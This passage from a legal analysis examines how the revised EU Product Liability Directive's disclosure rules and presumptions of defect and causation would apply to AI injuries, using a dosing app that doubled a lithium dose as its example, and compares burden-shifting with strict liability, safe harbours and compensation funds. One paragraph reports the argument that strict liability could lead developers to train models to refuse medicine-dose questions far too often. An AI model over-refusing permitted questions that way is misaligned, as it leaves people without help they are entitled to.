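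The rule on obvious malfunctions resembles the American doctrine of res ipsa loquitur ("the thing speaks for itself"). Recital 46 gives the example of a glass bottle that explodes in normal use. The woman's case is less obvious, because a pharmacist would have to point out that the schedule doubled her dose. The developer could also argue that a model which picks its words partly at random is working as designed when it occasionally makes a mistake, but this is a poor argument because patients judge the app by the dose it gives them. Her bigger difficulty is that paragraph 2(c) applies only if she has already shown that the malfunction caused her injury, so the ibuprofen's role would still be in dispute.

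Paragraph 3 deals with the ibuprofen better. Once she has established the defect, the court presumes that the defect caused her injury if the injury is typical of it, and lithium poisoning is typical of a doubled dose. Under the withdrawn directive, she would have had to prove this link herself. The companies would now have to show that the ibuprofen caused the poisoning, using her kidney function, her blood tests and the amount she took. The court could reduce her damages if her own carelessness contributed to the poisoning.

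It is unclear whether one presumption can support another. Paragraph 3 applies where a claimant has "established" the defect. Suppose the app company refuses to disclose its tests, so the court presumes a defect. If a presumed defect counts as established, the court would also presume causation, and the company's refusal could decide almost the whole case. This reading seems reasonable, since an unrebutted presumption normally has the same effect as proof. A cautious judge might still want independent evidence of the defect, because it is hard to say which injuries are typical of a defect nobody has identified.

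### Does breaking the AI Act count?

The second route to a presumed defect depends on which laws contain "mandatory product safety requirements". The AI Act's rules on data quality, accuracy and human oversight for high-risk systems look like good candidates because they are partly meant to protect people's health. The directive's Recital 46 also mentions products that lack a legally required means of logging their operation, which closely matches the Act's logging rule.

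A breach of the Act would qualify only if the rule broken is meant to prevent the kind of damage the person suffered. Deleting logs too early may not qualify, because paragraph 2(b) requires that the *product* break a rule, and an app that recorded everything correctly may comply even if the company later deletes the records illegally.

The Act's postponed duties for high-risk systems also have not started. Until they do, the woman may find the EU's medical device rules more useful, because they already apply and require medical software to perform repeatably and reliably. If the app is a medical device, and a replay gives her a safe schedule in most runs but a dangerous one in 12 out of 1,000, her expert could argue that the app breaks this requirement.

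Wagner points out a contradiction in the directive. Article 7 makes a product defective if it lacks the safety required by law, but Article 10 only requires courts to presume a defect when a product breaks a safety rule, and a company can rebut that presumption. If Article 7 prevails, a company could not argue that its product was safe despite the breach. Germany copied both provisions, and Wagner expects the EU's Court of Justice to resolve the conflict.

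### When is proof too difficult, and what is "likely"?

Paragraph 4 contains the presumption most clearly written with AI in mind. Under Recital 48, judges should decide case by case whether proof is excessively difficult. The recital lists machine learning among the signs of complexity, along with causal links that a claimant could prove only by explaining "the inner workings of an AI system". The woman would have to give reasons why proof is excessively difficult, but she would not have to prove the difficulty or explain how the model's design causes it.

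No expert can yet reliably explain why a model doubled a dose, so nearly every claimant who needed such an explanation could meet this condition. A company's best reply is that the claimant doesn't need one. If the developer hands over the full log and lets her expert run a replay, she may be able to prove that the app gives dangerous schedules without anyone looking inside the model. As with the withdrawn directive, developers therefore have a reason to cooperate, but also to give her more files than she can review.

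A toxicologist can study the ibuprofen with ordinary methods, so a judge might decide that proof is hard but not excessively hard. Recital 48, though, gives the example of a link between a medicine and an illness, which suggests that purely medical uncertainty can make proof excessively hard.

She must then show that the defect or the causal link is likely. The directive does not define "likely", and its meaning could decide many cases. According to recital 48, courts should require less than the usual standard of proof, which in many countries is a high degree of probability. Suppose her toxicologist thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that the schedule caused the poisoning and a 40 per cent chance that the ibuprofen did. A German judge applying the ordinary standard might reject her claim. If "likely" means more likely than not, the judge would have to presume that the schedule caused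 the poisoning unless the companies proved otherwise.

That definition works less well in Ireland, where civil claimants already have to show only that their account is more likely than not. If "likely" in paragraph 4 also means more likely than not, the paragraph gives an Irish claimant almost nothing. If it means something weaker, such as a 40 per cent chance, she could win on a point that was probably false. The wording leaves some room for the weaker meaning, because recital 48 refers only to the defect being "*a* likely cause" of the damage, and an injury can have more than one.

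A court can also presume both the defect and causation. If there is a 70 per cent chance that the app was defective, and a 60 per cent chance that such a defect would have caused the poisoning, the chance that both are true is 0.7 × 0.6, or 42 per cent. The woman could win even though her account as a whole was probably wrong. American courts can reach the same result, because they generally apply the standard of proof to each part of a claim separately. The problem is smaller under the ordinary German standard, since two points that are each 95 per cent certain still have about a 90 per cent chance of both being true.

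### What if the log no longer exists?

Like the withdrawn directive, Article 9 covers only evidence at a company's disposal. If the app company deletes the woman's conversation after the court orders disclosure, it has failed to comply, and the court should presume a defect. But if a routine policy deleted the log a month after the conversation, the company no longer has anything to disclose, so the presumption in paragraph 2(a), read literally, would not apply.

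The woman could reply that this reading rewards companies for keeping as little evidence as possible, even though recital 46 describes the presumption as an incentive to disclose. Her argument would be strongest if the company deleted the log after she complained in writing. But the directive contains no general duty to preserve evidence, and recital 43 leaves penalties for non-disclosure to national law. Judges in different countries might disagree about whether to treat the deletion as a refusal to disclose or as bad luck.

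Paragraph 4 may help her more. It applies to excessive difficulties "in particular" because of technical or scientific complexity, so other causes can count too. She could argue that the log's deletion, whatever the company's motive, makes it excessively difficult to prove what she typed. She could then use her screenshots and pill bottles to show that her account is likely.

A similar question arises when a log is on someone else's computer. If the app company's contract lets it fetch conversations from the developer's servers, those conversations are arguably at its disposal. American judges ask much the same question when deciding whether a company controls a record.

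### The defence that nobody could have known

Under the development risk defence, a company can avoid liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect, even if the claimant has proved the defect or the court has presumed it. Courts judge this by the most advanced scientific and technical knowledge accessible at the time, regardless of what the company itself knew.

An AI developer might find this defence attractive. The woman says proof is excessively difficult because nobody understands how the model works, and the developer could reply that this also made the defect impossible to discover. But a developer can discover an error without being able to explain it. If the model doubles the dose in 12 out of 1,000 runs, anyone who asked it about missed lithium doses a few hundred times would probably have noticed the error. The defence makes more sense for an error that appears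 only after a strange combination of messages that no tester could reasonably have tried.

The defence is also weaker for a product that stays under its manufacturer's control, because knowledge gained after launch counts too. A hosted model stays under the developer's control for as long as the developer can update it. If users reported doubled doses in May and the woman fell ill in August, the developer could hardly claim that the problem was still undiscoverable.

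The defence is especially hard to use when the court has presumed a defect because the company failed to disclose evidence. To prove that nobody could have found the defect, the company would first have to identify it, which would probably require the records it had refused to disclose.

Wagner knows of no German case in forty years in which a manufacturer used the defence successfully. German courts do not allow it for manufacturing defects. If they accepted Herbosch's proposal to treat inadequate training data as a manufacturing defect, developers could not use the defence against claims about that data.

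### Who has passed a national law?

EU countries have to write the directive into their own law by 9 December 2026, and many were slow to do so. Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive*, a law firm's survey from June 2026, found that only Hungary had adopted its law, while ten other countries had published drafts. According to Januschewsky's *Neue Produkthaftung* (2026), Germany's parliament passed its act on 8 October and the government published it on 27 October. In Austria, the justice ministry's draft was open for comment until 12 November, and the parliament's website still showed no government bill on 4 December.

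A delay could hurt claimants, because a directive binds governments and an individual generally cannot enforce it directly against a company. Until Austria passes its law, a patient in Vienna would have to rely on an act from 1988. Judges must interpret that act in line with the directive as far as they can, but they could hardly read the directive's five new presumptions into it. The patient might be able to claim compensation from the Austrian state for the delay. Austria's draft would apply to products marketed after 8 December, so a law passed in the spring might still cover an app launched at Christmas. Januschewsky, who is about to release an app, advises other small software makers to act as if the new rules already applied.

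Countries cannot make the rules stricter or more lenient unless the directive allows it, but their laws already differ. For example, they can choose whether to allow the development risk defence, under which a manufacturer is not liable for a defect that was undiscoverable at the time. The German government's bill and Sweden's draft keep this defence, while Finland's draft leaves it out, as Finnish law has long done. A patient injured by an undiscoverable error could therefore win compensation in Finland but not in Sweden.

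Jones Day also found differences between countries that the directive did not provide for. Under the Swedish draft, a court can apply the presumption for excessive difficulty only after disclosure. In Finland, a claimant would not have to request disclosure first, though that might strengthen her case. The Swedish draft also appears to allow the presumption for an obvious malfunction even when the company denies there was one. That would help the woman, because recital 46 seems meant for defects that nobody disputes.

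### Industry's objections

Business groups complain most about the burden of proof. Jones Day, which advises companies, warns that makers of complex products will have to prove them safe even if the claimant has not proved a defect. It also notes that Sweden regards the presumptions as reversing the burden in practice. The EU drafted recital 48 with the stated aim of avoiding such a reversal.

The complaint is too broad for most of Article 10. A company can avoid the first presumption by handing over its evidence, and the next three require the claimant to prove something substantial, such as a broken safety rule. The complaint is fairer for paragraph 4. If judges accept that any case about machine learning is excessively difficult to prove, a claimant will only have to show that her account is likely, and the company will have to disprove it. How far the burden of proof shifts therefore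 depends mostly on how much evidence judges require to find an account likely.

Disclosure is the other main complaint. In *Regierungsentwurf für ein Gesetz zur Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026), DIHK, which represents Germany's chambers of commerce, urged lawmakers to keep the rules on evidence procedurally fair. Jones Day says that trade secret protections in the Netherlands do not apply automatically and may be too weak. This is a reasonable worry for developers whose test methods would interest a competitor. The directive requires countries to give judges the power to protect trade secrets, but a judge who rarely handles them may not know which parts of a test report are sensitive.

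Germany's upper house of parliament, the Bundesrat, said the stricter evidence rules and the end of liability caps would make product liability more expensive for manufacturers, but accepted this as an unavoidable result of the directive. The German government's bill, *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026), puts the cost of disclosure at about €26,000 a year for all companies together. That figure looks far too low for AI cases, since a single dispute over a developer's logs could easily cost more. The government may expect German courts to order disclosure only rarely.

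Wagner says companies that complain about lawsuits and lost innovation should have objected while the EU was writing the directive. That is a good reason for Germany not to weaken the rules on its own, but it does not show that the complaints are wrong. The argument about innovation returned in October 2026, when members of the European Parliament disagreed about whether to bring back separate AI liability rules. Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, quotes a Green member's reply: "If a phone charger explodes in your house, we never call it innovative." The comparison suits a dosing app better than a general chatbot, whose answers a court may treat as information.

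The Commission must report on the directive's costs and benefits by 9 December 2030. It will run a public database of final judgments from national appeal and supreme courts, but cases that settle after a disclosure order will not appear there.

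## Would shifting the burden of proof lead to better outcomes?

The argument for shifting the burden of proof to AI developers has three premises. A developer can produce the evidence more cheaply than the person its system injured. The developer will produce it if withholding it would mean losing the case. Courts will then make fewer mistakes, because they will see more of the evidence.

### Who can produce the evidence more cheaply?

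Hay and Spier (1997), in *Burdens of Proof in Civil Litigation*, turned the first premise into a rule. In their model, the party with the burden presents evidence only if the evidence supports its side, and the other party presents nothing. Giving the claimant the burden therefore costs money only when she is right, and giving it to the defendant costs money only when the defendant is right. A court that wants to keep costs down should give the claimant the burden if

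chance that the claim is valid × claimant's cost < chance that it is invalid × defendant's cost

To use invented figures, proving how often the app gives dangerous schedules might cost the woman with lithium poisoning $150,000, while the developer can search its own logs for $15,000. If 40 per cent of such claims are valid, and the party with the burden pays for evidence only when the facts support its case, the average cost per case is $60,000 with the burden on her and $9,000 with the burden on the developer. If only 10 per cent were valid, the developer would still be the cheaper choice, at $13,500 compared with $15,000.

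A smaller gap in costs can reverse the result. In Hay and Spier's example, the claimant's costs are 50 per cent higher than the defendant's, and nine defendants in ten obey the law. The claimant should then keep the burden unless what the court already knows about the accident is at least six times as likely to result from careless conduct as from careful conduct. Hay and Spier think discovery often makes the two sides' costs similar, which helps explain why claimants normally bear the burden. But they also count the cost of discovery itself, including the time a claimant spends on files that turn out to be useless. AI companies have many files, so this cost could be high in AI cases.

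The comparison also depends on which fact must be proved. The woman can produce her hospital file more easily than anyone else, so she is the better party to prove that the schedule, not the ibuprofen, poisoned her. But nobody can reliably explain why the model doubled the dose, so whoever has the burden of proof on that question loses, and shifting the burden produces no new evidence.

Some evidence exists only if someone decided to create it before the accident. Guerra, Luppi and Parisi (*Presumption of Negligence*, 2015) would therefore consider who is the "best discovery-bearer", which depends partly on who can most effectively invest in recording what happens. The app company could have logged every conversation for a few dollars a month, while the woman could only have taken more screenshots. They also prefer to put the burden on a party that does not already bear the loss when nobody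 is at fault. In negligence the injured person bears that loss, so this also favors putting the burden on the company.

### Will the developer produce it?

Hay and Spier illustrate the second premise with the example of perfectly reliable evidence, such as an undisputed video. Both parties know what it shows and expect the court to rule for the claimant if nobody presents it. A careful defendant would play the video, so one who doesn't was probably careless.

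Hay and Spier's model assumes that the court sees either all of the evidence or none of it. They justify this by supposing that if one party presents a misleading selection, the other will supply the rest. The woman could not do that. A developer with the burden of proof might show the jury ten safety tests that its AI passed and leave out the one it failed. Shifting the burden therefore works much better alongside disclosure orders, which would let her expert look for tests the developer had left out.

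A developer that did nothing wrong might also choose not to present evidence. Hay's *Allocating the Burden of Proof* points out that a party will present evidence only if its chance of winning, multiplied by the amount at stake, exceeds the cost of presenting it. If someone claims $20,000 and a proper search of the logs would cost $50,000, even a developer that is certain to win will pay the claim instead. It might do the same if it valued the secrecy of its test methods more than the sum in dispute. For small claims, then, a presumption can transfer money to claimants without leading developers to disclose any evidence.

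Hay and Spier use "burden of proof" to mean only the burden of production, though, which is the duty to present evidence. A court could shift that burden alone, and the woman would still lose if the evidence were evenly balanced. Ramakrishnan mentions a stronger option for clear malfunctions, in which the developer would also have to persuade the jury that it had been careful. Shifting only the burden of production could bring out many of the same records, with less risk that a careful developer loses because the evidence is inconclusive.

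### Would courts make fewer mistakes?

Suppose 100 people sue over harmful answers from AI systems, and 40 of them have valid claims. Under the ordinary burden, 30 per cent of the valid claims and 5 per cent of the invalid ones succeed. The courts wrongly reject 28 claims and wrongly accept 3, for a total of 31 mistakes. Under a presumption, 80 per cent of the valid claims and 20 per cent of the invalid ones succeed. The courts then wrongly reject 8 claims and wrongly accept 12, for a total of 20.

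If only 10 of the 100 claims are valid, the same presumption increases the number of mistakes from 11.5 to 20, because 18 of the 90 invalid claims now succeed. The presumption reduces mistakes only if more than about 23 claims in 100 are valid, and nobody knows what share of AI injury claims are valid.

The result also depends on how easily a careful developer can rebut the presumption. In this table, 80 per cent of valid claims succeed whenever a presumption applies.

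| Invalid claims that succeed | Mistakes if 40 of 100 claims are valid | Mistakes if 10 of 100 claims are valid | Valid claims per 100 above which the presumption helps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% (easy to rebut) | 14 | 11 | 9 |
| 20% | 20 | 20 | 23 |
| 40% (hard to rebut) | 32 | 38 | 41 |
| 5% (no presumption) | 31 | 11.5 | Does not apply |

A presumption about what the woman typed probably belongs in the top row, because a company that kept the log can settle the point in minutes. It is very hard to disprove a presumption that a skipped test would have prevented her injury, so that one belongs nearer the third row.

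These totals treat every mistake as equally bad, which may be wrong. Hay notes that holding a blameless company liable can discourage useful activity, while rejecting a valid claim can leave a careless company with too little reason to improve. If only 10 claims in 100 are valid and 20 per cent of invalid claims succeed, the presumption is still the better rule as long as wrongly rejecting a claim is more than 2.7 times as bad as wrongly accepting one.

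The totals also leave out people who never sue. Suppose that, besides the 40 people with valid claims, another 30 have valid claims they cannot afford to bring. If we count them, the ordinary burden leads to 61 wrong outcomes. The presumption would lead to 26 if it led all 30 to sue. It would then have to attract 175 additional invalid claims to produce as many wrong outcomes as the ordinary burden.

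### Which claims would people bring?

The cost of experts can decide whether a valid claim reaches a court. In a milder case of lithium poisoning, for example, a patient might have a claim worth $200,000. Without the companies' records, she has a 20 per cent chance of winning and needs $150,000 worth of expert work, because her experts have to study the system from outside. She would win $40,000 on average, so she would expect to lose money by suing. If the companies disclose the log, the old model and their test results, her chance rises to 60 per cent and the expert work costs $60,000. She would then win $120,000 on average, or $60,000 after paying the experts.

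A lawyer might still turn her down. American injury lawyers usually work for a share of the winnings, often a third, and pay the experts in advance. A third of $200,000 is about $67,000, so a 60 per cent chance of winning it is worth $40,000. But the lawyer also has a 40 per cent chance of losing the $60,000 paid to the experts, an average loss of $24,000. That leaves $16,000 for what could be years of work. Disclosure helps someone with a modest injury much more if several patients can share the cost of the experts.

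Making claims easier to win could also attract weaker ones. Hay gives two reasons why people may bring bad claims in practice: claimants are often unsure whether they are right, and most can settle. If claimants always knew the truth and every case went to trial, Hay argues, no one would have a reason to bring a bad claim, and the defendant should always have the burden. Uncertainty and settlement both apply to AI disputes. The woman, for example, may be unsure because she doesn't remember which tablet strength she typed.

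Even a claimant who knows she is wrong has a reason to sue, because the defendant may settle. In Hay's example, a valid claim is worth 100 and either side would have to spend 25 to present the evidence. If the defendant has the burden of proof, it will pay up to 25 to get rid of a worthless claim. If the claimant has the burden, she may accept as little as 75 for a valid one, so the cost of proof hurts the party that is in the right under either rule.

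The pressure on a blameless developer to settle grows if courts make mistakes. Suppose rebutting the patient's $200,000 claim would cost the developer $50,000 and still leave a 20 per cent chance of losing. Going to trial would cost it $90,000 on average, so it would be better off settling for any smaller amount. A large developer could discourage weak claims by building a reputation for refusing to settle them, but a small app company might not survive long enough to do so.

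### Would developers take more care?

Hay and Spier found that the burden of proof would not affect how careful companies are if the evidence were perfect and the law set an efficient standard of care. A company would lose exactly when it had been careless, whoever had to present the evidence. Guerra, Luppi and Parisi (2022), in *Do presumptions of negligence incentivize optimal precautions?*, show that the burden does affect how careful companies are when evidence is imperfect. Presuming negligence gives companies a stronger reason to be careful where injured people have trouble proving it.

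A presumption can make developers more careful even when it does not make courts more accurate. If the valid claims among the 100 lawsuits are those against careless developers, then under the ordinary burden a careless developer loses 30 per cent of the time and a careful one 5 per cent. Being careful therefore saves a developer an average of 25 per cent of a $200,000 claim, or $50,000. Under the presumption, the rates are 80 and 20 per cent, so being careful saves $120,000. Even if the presumption is so hard to rebut that careful developers lose 40 per cent of the time, being careful still saves $80,000.

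Shifting the burden also makes careful developers pay more. In the same example, their average loss per claim rises from $10,000 to $40,000, before legal costs. A company might respond by dropping a useful feature instead of improving it.

Several European countries already accept this trade-off for road accidents. Guerra and colleagues describe a German rule under which a driver who injures someone must prove that he was not at fault, and an Italian rule that presumes both drivers in a collision are equally at fault. These rules suggest that courts can apply such presumptions to large numbers of ordinary accidents. AI cases may be harder, because judges understand driving much better than model training and a driver can explain what he did.

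Sanchirico (2008), in *A Primary Activity Approach to Proof Burdens*, reaches the opposite conclusion about incentives. He finds that when a dispute is about one party's conduct, that party has the strongest incentive to behave well if the other party bears the burden of proof. This would leave the burden with the woman. But the companies would have that incentive only if she could get evidence against them, so his finding is a better argument against presumptions than against disclosure.

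### Would they keep better records?

Discovery can discourage people from recording evidence. Parisi, Pi and Guerra (2022), in *Access to Evidence in Private International Law*, show this with a driver deciding whether to buy a dashboard camera. The footage would help him in court if he had been careful, but hurt him if he had been careless and had to hand it over.

| Who has the burden of proof | Must the driver disclose the footage? | What the footage saves him if he was careful | What it costs him if he was careless | Does he buy the camera? |
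|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claimant | Yes | $1,000 | $4,000 | No |
| Claimant | No | $1,000 | Nothing | Indifferent |
| Driver | Yes | $3,000 | $2,000 | Indifferent |
| Driver | No | $3,000 | Nothing | Yes |

The top row is the usual American combination, and it gives the driver the least reason to record anything. The EU's new product liability law is closest to the third row, because it combines disclosure with presumptions. Drivers would use the most cameras under the fourth row, but the injured person would never see the footage that hurts the driver's case.

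Parisi and colleagues compare the saving with the cost as if the driver did not know whether he would be careful. If he knows he will be, the fourth column does not matter to him. If he bore the burden of proof, he would pay $1,000 to save $3,000, even if he had to disclose the footage. A careless driver would not buy the camera. By the same logic, careful AI companies would keep logs and careless ones would not, so a missing log would be stronger evidence of fault than it is today.

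The effect on AI developers is probably smaller than the example suggests, because they also keep logs to fix errors and improve their models. The effect could be larger for records with little commercial value, such as old model versions or a note of which safeguards were on.

A legislature could instead require companies to keep logs, but Parisi and colleagues warn that such requirements quickly go out of date as recording technology improves, and that lawmakers may not know which kind of record suits each situation. A presumption lets the company choose which records to keep, which would be useful for AI because a chatbot and a delivery robot need very different ones. But the company could choose badly, and the injured person would find out only after the accident.

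### Would they run more safety tests, or fewer?

A company that looks for dangers in its product creates evidence against itself. If the developer tests lithium questions and finds 12 dangerous answers in 1,000, the woman's lawyer can use the result to show that the developer knew about the problem, which could also expose it to punitive damages. If the developer had never run the test, she would have much less to show a jury. Ramakrishnan thinks this problem is worse for AI than for products such as chemicals and cars, whose makers face regulators that can require them to test for dangers or report them.

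Ramakrishnan says strict liability would only partly solve the problem. Claimants would not have to prove what the company knew, but evidence that it knew about a danger would still lead juries to award more money. Proof that a model can cause a certain injury would also help claimants establish causation, which they must still do under strict liability. Developers, meanwhile, could not use good testing as a defence.

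In his example, a developer is deciding whether to let anyone download its model. If it does, it will have no logs of how people use the model, and someone hurt in a cyberattack may be unable to prove which model the attacker used. Under both liability rules, the developer benefits from choosing the option that leaves less evidence, but in a negligence case a jury can at least consider whether that choice was reasonable.

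A presumption of negligence would encourage testing more than strict liability would. A developer that had tested its system on lithium questions and fixed the errors could show the jury its results, while one that had skipped the tests would have no such evidence. The presumption would not help much with a developer that expected bad results and did not intend to fix them, since it would still be safer for that developer not to test.

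Ramakrishnan therefore suggests that legislatures consider extra damages for developers that fail to take reasonable steps to discover and disclose the injuries they cause, or to hire independent experts to look for risks. He doubts that any liability rule can fully remove the incentive to avoid finding out. He thinks the law must also require developers to investigate risks before anyone is hurt, and let independent people check their work.

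Presumptions and strict liability could also give claimants less reason to investigate. Someone who has to prove negligence must find out what the company did, but if the woman could win with a screenshot, her lawyer might never ask for the emails. Ramakrishnan describes research suggesting that such investigations have exposed dangerous products and led to car recalls. He also quotes a summary of studies that found that damage to a company's reputation deters it more than the money it pays.

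He replies to this objection that it is wrong to make a person with a strong claim pay for an investigation for the public's benefit. He also argues that claimants will investigate anyway, because evidence of bad behaviour increases what they can win. The first suits against OpenAI support this second argument. The complaint by Adam Raine's parents, for instance, alleges that the company squeezed months of planned safety testing into one week, although the chatbot's messages to their son were already strong evidence.

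### Strict liability

Some of those who want to help injured people favour strict liability, which makes people pay for the harm they cause even if they were careful. Weil, in *Your AI Breaks It?*, compares developing frontier AI to blasting with dynamite or keeping a tiger, which are already subject to strict liability. Noto La Diega and Bezerra (2024), in *Can there be responsible AI without AI liability?*, argue that disclosure and a presumption of causation are not enough when language models behave unpredictably, and would like EU law to move towards strict liability. Under strict liability, the woman would still have to prove that the schedule poisoned her.

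Weil also argues that negligence cannot deal with behaviour that no known precaution would have prevented. Ramakrishnan answers that releasing a model despite such a risk can itself be careless. He found no case in which an AI developer had argued in its defence that nobody could have predicted or prevented its model's dangerous behaviour. Developers instead say they took reasonable precautions.

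His main objection to strict liability is that AI developers are not paid for all the good their models do, so making them pay for all the harm would make them too cautious. In one of his examples, which is close to the lithium case, a developer has to decide how freely its model should answer questions about safe doses of a common medicine. If the developer must pay whenever someone misuses the answer, it may train the model to refuse far too often. A patient who has missed several doses and cannot reach a pharmacist might then have to guess at a safe dose.

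To address this, Weil would have governments subsidise beneficial AI. Ramakrishnan replies that a general subsidy would not change the developer's decision about medicine questions, because the developer would still save money each time the model refused one. The government would have to subsidise particular answers in particular circumstances, which seems unworkable.

Other scholars reject a single rule for all AI. *Rethinking Robot Liability* (2026) criticises the growing support for blanket strict liability. Abraham and Sharkey (2026), in *Untangling AI Liability*, would apply negligence, product liability, strict liability or special legislation depending on the setting and the kind of harm. Herbosch thinks existing law needs only targeted changes, mainly for very complex systems and those that bring large benefits to people who do not pay for them. A mixed approach could treat a dosing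 app more strictly than a general chatbot, which makes sense because the app's maker has only one function to get right. But Abraham and Sharkey ask whether courts can apply such different rules to what looks like one subject.

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, has proposed an American model bill that limits strict liability to catastrophes. *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) would make frontier developers strictly liable for harms such as mass deaths from a bioweapon that an AI helped to create, but not for one patient's lithium poisoning.

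Ramakrishnan thinks strict liability works worst for catastrophes, because a developer cannot lose more than it owns. In his example, a developer worth less than $1 trillion can release a model in two ways, each with a 1 per cent risk of disaster. The disaster would cost $1 trillion with the first release and $5 trillion with the second, but the second is more profitable. Under strict liability, either disaster would bankrupt the developer, so it has no financial reason to choose the safer release. Under negligence, choosing the safer release might persuade a jury that the developer had been careful, and so save it from bankruptcy. This assumes that juries would reward the safer choice even after a trillion-dollar disaster, which is far from certain.

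### Disclosure, safe harbours and compensation funds

Legislatures could also require disclosure and leave the burden of proof where it is. In the example of the $200,000 claim, disclosure alone made the case worth bringing. This approach also keeps a careful developer from having to pay damages just because the evidence is evenly balanced. Its weakness, as with the EU's disclosure rules, is that a company with no records has nothing to disclose.

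A safe harbour, a rule that protects a company if it meets certain conditions, could deal with that weakness. Hacker recommends defining the conditions in numbers wherever possible so that companies can tell whether they meet them. For a dosing app, the conditions might be to keep logs for three years, test 500 dosing questions before each release and hand over the results within 30 days of a request. The ordinary burden of proof would apply to a company that did all this, while any other company would have to prove that it was not at fault.

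Companies would then have a reason to keep records, but they might also try to meet the number rather than make the product safe. A developer could test 500 questions about common painkillers and never ask about lithium. The safe harbour should therefore protect a company only from the presumption, so that the woman could still win by proving from the records that the testing was careless.

The most radical alternative is a no-fault compensation fund. The United States has run one for vaccine injuries since 1988, paid for by a tax on vaccines. It presumes that the vaccine caused any listed injury that appears within a set time of vaccination. Ramakrishnan cites research by Nora Freeman Engstrom, a law professor who credits manufacturers' protection from lawsuits with reviving vaccine research and production.

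A similar fund for AI could pay the woman without investigating what the developer knew. It would still need the log, or at least her screenshots, to check that an AI had given her the schedule. The fund would also do little to make developers careful unless it charged them more when their systems hurt more people. To do that, it would have to identify which system had caused each injury.

Ramakrishnan sees a case for government compensation, especially if AI causes widespread unemployment. But he thinks it would be wasteful to make people prove a legal claim against a developer before the government paid them. He also doubts that a compensation fund should cover only harm caused by AI. A patient whose pharmacist doubled her lithium by mistake would be just as ill as the app's user, and it is hard to see why only she should have to sue.
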